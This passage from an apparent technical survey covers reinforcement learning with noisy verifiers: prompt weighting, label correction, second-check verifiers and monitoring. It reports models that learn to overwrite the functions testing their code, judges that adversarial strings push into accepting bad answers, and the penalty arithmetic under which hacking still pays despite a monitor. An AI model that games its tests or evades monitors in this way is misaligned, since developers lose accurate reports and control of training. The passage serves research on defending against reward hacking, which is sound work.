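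Capping the weights keeps the hard prompts but limits their influence. Suppose the model solves 90% of the prompts in a dataset half the time and the other 10% once in a hundred attempts. If each prompt is weighted by one divided by its pass rate, as measured by the same verifier, the hard 10% would take up 65% of the samples. With groups of eight, about 17% of GRPO's positive reinforcement would then go to incorrect attempts, compared with 3% under equal sampling. Capping the weight at 4, about twice that of the easier prompts, lowers the 17% to 4%.

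A cap matters less for a rule based on the failure rate, because such a rule can never give a prompt more than twice the weight of one with a pass rate of one half. For that rule, it may be more useful to limit how often a prompt can return, as VCRL does by replaying each stored prompt at most twice. These benefits are calculated, and an experiment with known errors would be needed to measure how much a cap lowers accuracy on sound prompts.

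### Choosing prompts by progress

Present uncertainty cannot distinguish a prompt the model is learning from one with random or arbitrary grading, but a record over time sometimes can. The simplest measure is

progress = recent pass rate − earlier pass rate

If a task is ambiguous or its test is flaky, the pass rate can stay near one half however much the model improves. Variance-based selection would keep choosing such prompts even though their progress is about zero. A sound prompt whose pass rate has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 shows clear progress. Selecting prompts by progress resembles RHO-LOSS, which also tries to separate what a model can still learn from what is merely hard to predict.

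Progress is difficult to measure with few attempts. If a prompt's true pass rate stays at one half, two groups of eight attempts will still show a gain of at least 0.25 about 23% of the time. A rule that picks the largest gains would fill much of the batch with prompts that appear to improve only by chance. With 64 attempts in each period, the chance of such a gain falls to about 0.3%. A developer can pool attempts from several passes instead of sampling more, but then the measure is slow to reflect real changes. The rule also needs to revisit prompts with no recent progress, because the model may become able to learn from them later.

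A successful hack also looks like progress. When a model learns to overwrite the tests, or to give the wrong answer listed in a faulty key, the pass rate on affected prompts may climb from near zero to near one, faster than on most problems it solves legitimately. Progress-based selection would then favour the affected prompts while the model is learning the bad behaviour. Progress in the training reward can therefore screen out noise that the model cannot learn, but finding a hack requires a score that the hack does not affect.

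### Correcting the update

The simplest change to the update is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. This adds no computation and gives a lone reward less weight. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, without the division, random errors shrink the average update by the same factor, J, on hard and easy prompts. But the change did not help when Zhu and Kang trained on a dataset with half of the answer keys wrong.

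If a developer knows the error rates, a correction can make each reward accurate on average:

corrected reward = (reward − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

With ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.6 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.4. A correct attempt then receives 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one receives 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this rescaling, so El Mansouri and colleagues either leave the division out or divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation.

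The researchers estimated the verifier's error rates on 20% of the data, about 1,500 problems in GSM8K. They created wrong answers for this estimate by changing numbers in correct ones. These altered answers may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. With a learned reward model as the verifier, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

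In the version without the division, a correction that uses one pair of error rates for the whole dataset multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but it does not make wrong rewards less influential than right ones. The stronger reward could also explain an odd result in the experiments with artificial noise, where a corrected Llama model scored 71.0% and one trained on clean rewards scored 65.7%.

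The version that estimates the standard deviation has a different weakness: the size of its updates on very hard prompts depends heavily on a number the developer picks. The true variance on these prompts is close to zero, so an estimate from a few attempts is often zero or negative, and the program replaces it with that small positive number. El Mansouri and colleagues leave error rates that vary with difficulty to future work, though prioritizing hard prompts makes that variation important.

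Gupta and Joshi describe a related method, forward correction, that needs only the false-negative rate. A small model estimates that rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers. When a checker rejected certain formats, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Zhu and Kang tested forward correction on wrong answer keys. Even when given the true error rates, it did not consistently improve on GRPO. On BIRD, their database dataset, it left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind training on corrected examples, and one large model did significantly worse with it than without it. This is probably because the error rate varied from question to question. When a prompt has a wrong key, the verifier rewards the wrong answer and rejects the right one, so the update points in the wrong direction. Adjusting for the average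 error rate changes the size of that update but doesn't reverse it.

### Replacing suspect labels during training

Reversing the update requires a different label for that prompt. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, propose taking the new label from the model once its answers have settled. They call this method Online Label Refinement (OLR). It relies on their finding that, with half of the labels wrong, the model's most common answer early in training became more accurate at a similar rate on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. The rates separated only later. Training on the correctly labelled problems seems to improve the model's answers to the mislabelled ones before the wrong labels have much effect.

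After about five passes through the data, OLR replaces a problem's label with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold. The share of attempts giving the most common answer must have been rising by more than about 0.05 per pass, and the current most common answer must also be the one that has ranked first most often so far. This adds negligible computing time.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. OLR raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 35.5% to 41.9% when half of the labels were replaced by wrong answers that the model itself produced, and from 36.1% to 44.9% when half were replaced by strings that the model would almost never produce. The model's most common answer was right for more than 90% of the problems that OLR selected. Dropping either condition lowered that accuracy by about 20 points.

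Keeping only the examples with the lowest loss, a remedy from supervised learning, can work badly in reinforcement learning. In the same experiments, it cut accuracy to 18.1% when the model could produce the wrong labels, below the 24.8% the model had scored before training. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often means only that all the attempts earned the same reward.

The theory behind OLR supports it less well on hard prompts. It assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. This assumption can easily fail on a problem where the model's most likely answer is wrong. The theory also assumes that training on correctly labelled problems helps with mislabelled ones, and it requires the share of wrong labels to stay below a threshold. The threshold is one third if training on a correctly labelled problem helps with a mislabelled problem half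 as much as a wrong label harms it, and the advantages are of equal size.

A rewarded wrong answer can also meet both of OLR's conditions, because its share rises and it keeps winning the vote. Yang and colleagues' experiment may understate this danger. They took the wrong labels from the model's latest attempts, so a problem's wrong label could change during training, whereas a faulty answer key rewards the same mistake every time. They also added OLR to ordinary GRPO, without a rule that favoured hard prompts.

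### Second checks on rejected and accepted answers

One remedy has been tested on hard prompts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. It addresses false negatives, such as correct answers in unfamiliar notation or written in words. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt for about 50% of the prompts, while larger language models found none for 35%. Many prompts therefore looked impossible only because the checker had rejected correct answers.

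Xu and colleagues chose 5,000 training problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved between 5% and 20% of the time. TinyV added 6% to the training compute and raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from one benchmark whose answers are hard to check. The average gains on the other three were 0.2 and 1.6 points, but the ordinary checker graded those benchmarks and may have missed some correct answers.

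The selection was fixed before training and included only problems known to produce false negatives, which favours TinyV. Xu and colleagues did not run the same comparison on randomly chosen problems. The experiment therefore shows that a second check can help on hard prompts with many false negatives, but not whether prioritizing hard prompts makes the check more valuable.

Rechecking rejected answers can backfire on very hard prompts, because nearly all the rejected answers are wrong. Suppose a model solves a prompt 1% of the time, and the first checker accepts 60% of correct answers and no incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 6 correct answers earn a reward. A second checker then accepts the other 4 correct answers, but also 2% of the 990 wrong ones. This adds about 20 false positives, so about two thirds of the rewards now go to wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues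 did not report TinyV's false-positive rate.

On such prompts it is safer to recheck the few answers that the verifier accepts. In 1,000 attempts at the same prompt, which the model solves 1% of the time, a verifier that has no false negatives but accepts 2% of wrong answers gives about 10 correct rewards and 20 false ones. If a second check of those 30 answers confirms 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the share of rewards that are correct rises from 34% to about 83%. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, raising the share from 98% to nearly 100% would take 510 checks, and 25 correct attempts would lose their rewards. A developer could therefore recheck rejected answers on prompts with moderate pass rates and accepted answers on prompts with low ones.

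The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Two checkers that use the same wrong answer key will also agree. For weak software tests, the second check could be a larger set of tests. If the answer key is suspect, the second check has to be a fresh solution, perhaps from a different model or a person.

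Training the judge to resist misleading input can also help. In another experiment in the survey, researchers fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had made it accept bad answers. False positives fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses they had caused. A new search still found strings that made the improved judges accept bad answers 9% to 31% of the time.

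### Watching for hacks during the run

No set of checks will remove every exploitable error, so Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted score beside the training reward and measuring the verifier's error rates on the model's own attempts at the start and end of training. A developer can do this with slower tests or human review on a small sample. With 200 randomly chosen attempts, the standard error of the trusted score is at most 3.5 percentage points.

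An overall average can hide grading errors on hard prompts, because those prompts supply few of the rewards. Reviewing a separate sample of rewarded attempts from prompts with low pass rates would help reveal these errors. If 30 out of 100 are wrong, favouring those prompts is probably a mistake, even if the verifier looks accurate overall. The main trusted score should still use a fixed random sample of prompts.

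Training on a trusted score is more demanding than monitoring one. According to the survey, training that had plateaued in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments was only delayed when every tenth step used a perfect verifier. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the rewarded trigger.

Training can penalise attempts that a monitor flags as suspected hacks, or screen them out so that they have no effect on the update. An experiment with Qwen3-4B compared the two methods on medium and hard LeetCode problems, where the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. Without a monitor, the trained model hacked 79% of the time. With a perfect monitor, the rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening, and in both cases the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

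Imperfect monitors gave less reliable results. A language model used as the monitor caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks but also flagged many innocent attempts. Penalties for flagged attempts still gave some protection, but screening failed in two of three runs. At a given monitor accuracy, screening harmed the model's coding ability slightly less than penalties did. The comparison is rough because each setting had only three runs.

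Hard prompts need a better monitor or a larger penalty for hacking, as one of the failures shows. A solution that passed earned 3 points, any properly formatted answer earned 0.5, and a flagged hack lost 3. A properly formatted hack that passes therefore earns 0.5 points if the monitor flags it and 3.5 if not. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. An honest failure earns only 0.5, so training still favours hacking on prompts that the model never solves honestly. If the model solves a prompt honestly half the time, honest attempts average 2 points, and the same monitor is enough to discourage hacking.

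For hacking to earn less on average than an honest failure, the penalty has to exceed 3 divided by the share of hacks that the monitor catches. The threshold is about 3.3 points if the monitor catches 90% of hacks, and 6 if it catches half. But with any penalty above 3, a correct solution flagged by mistake earns less than a failed one, and on a hard prompt that may be the only correct solution in the group.
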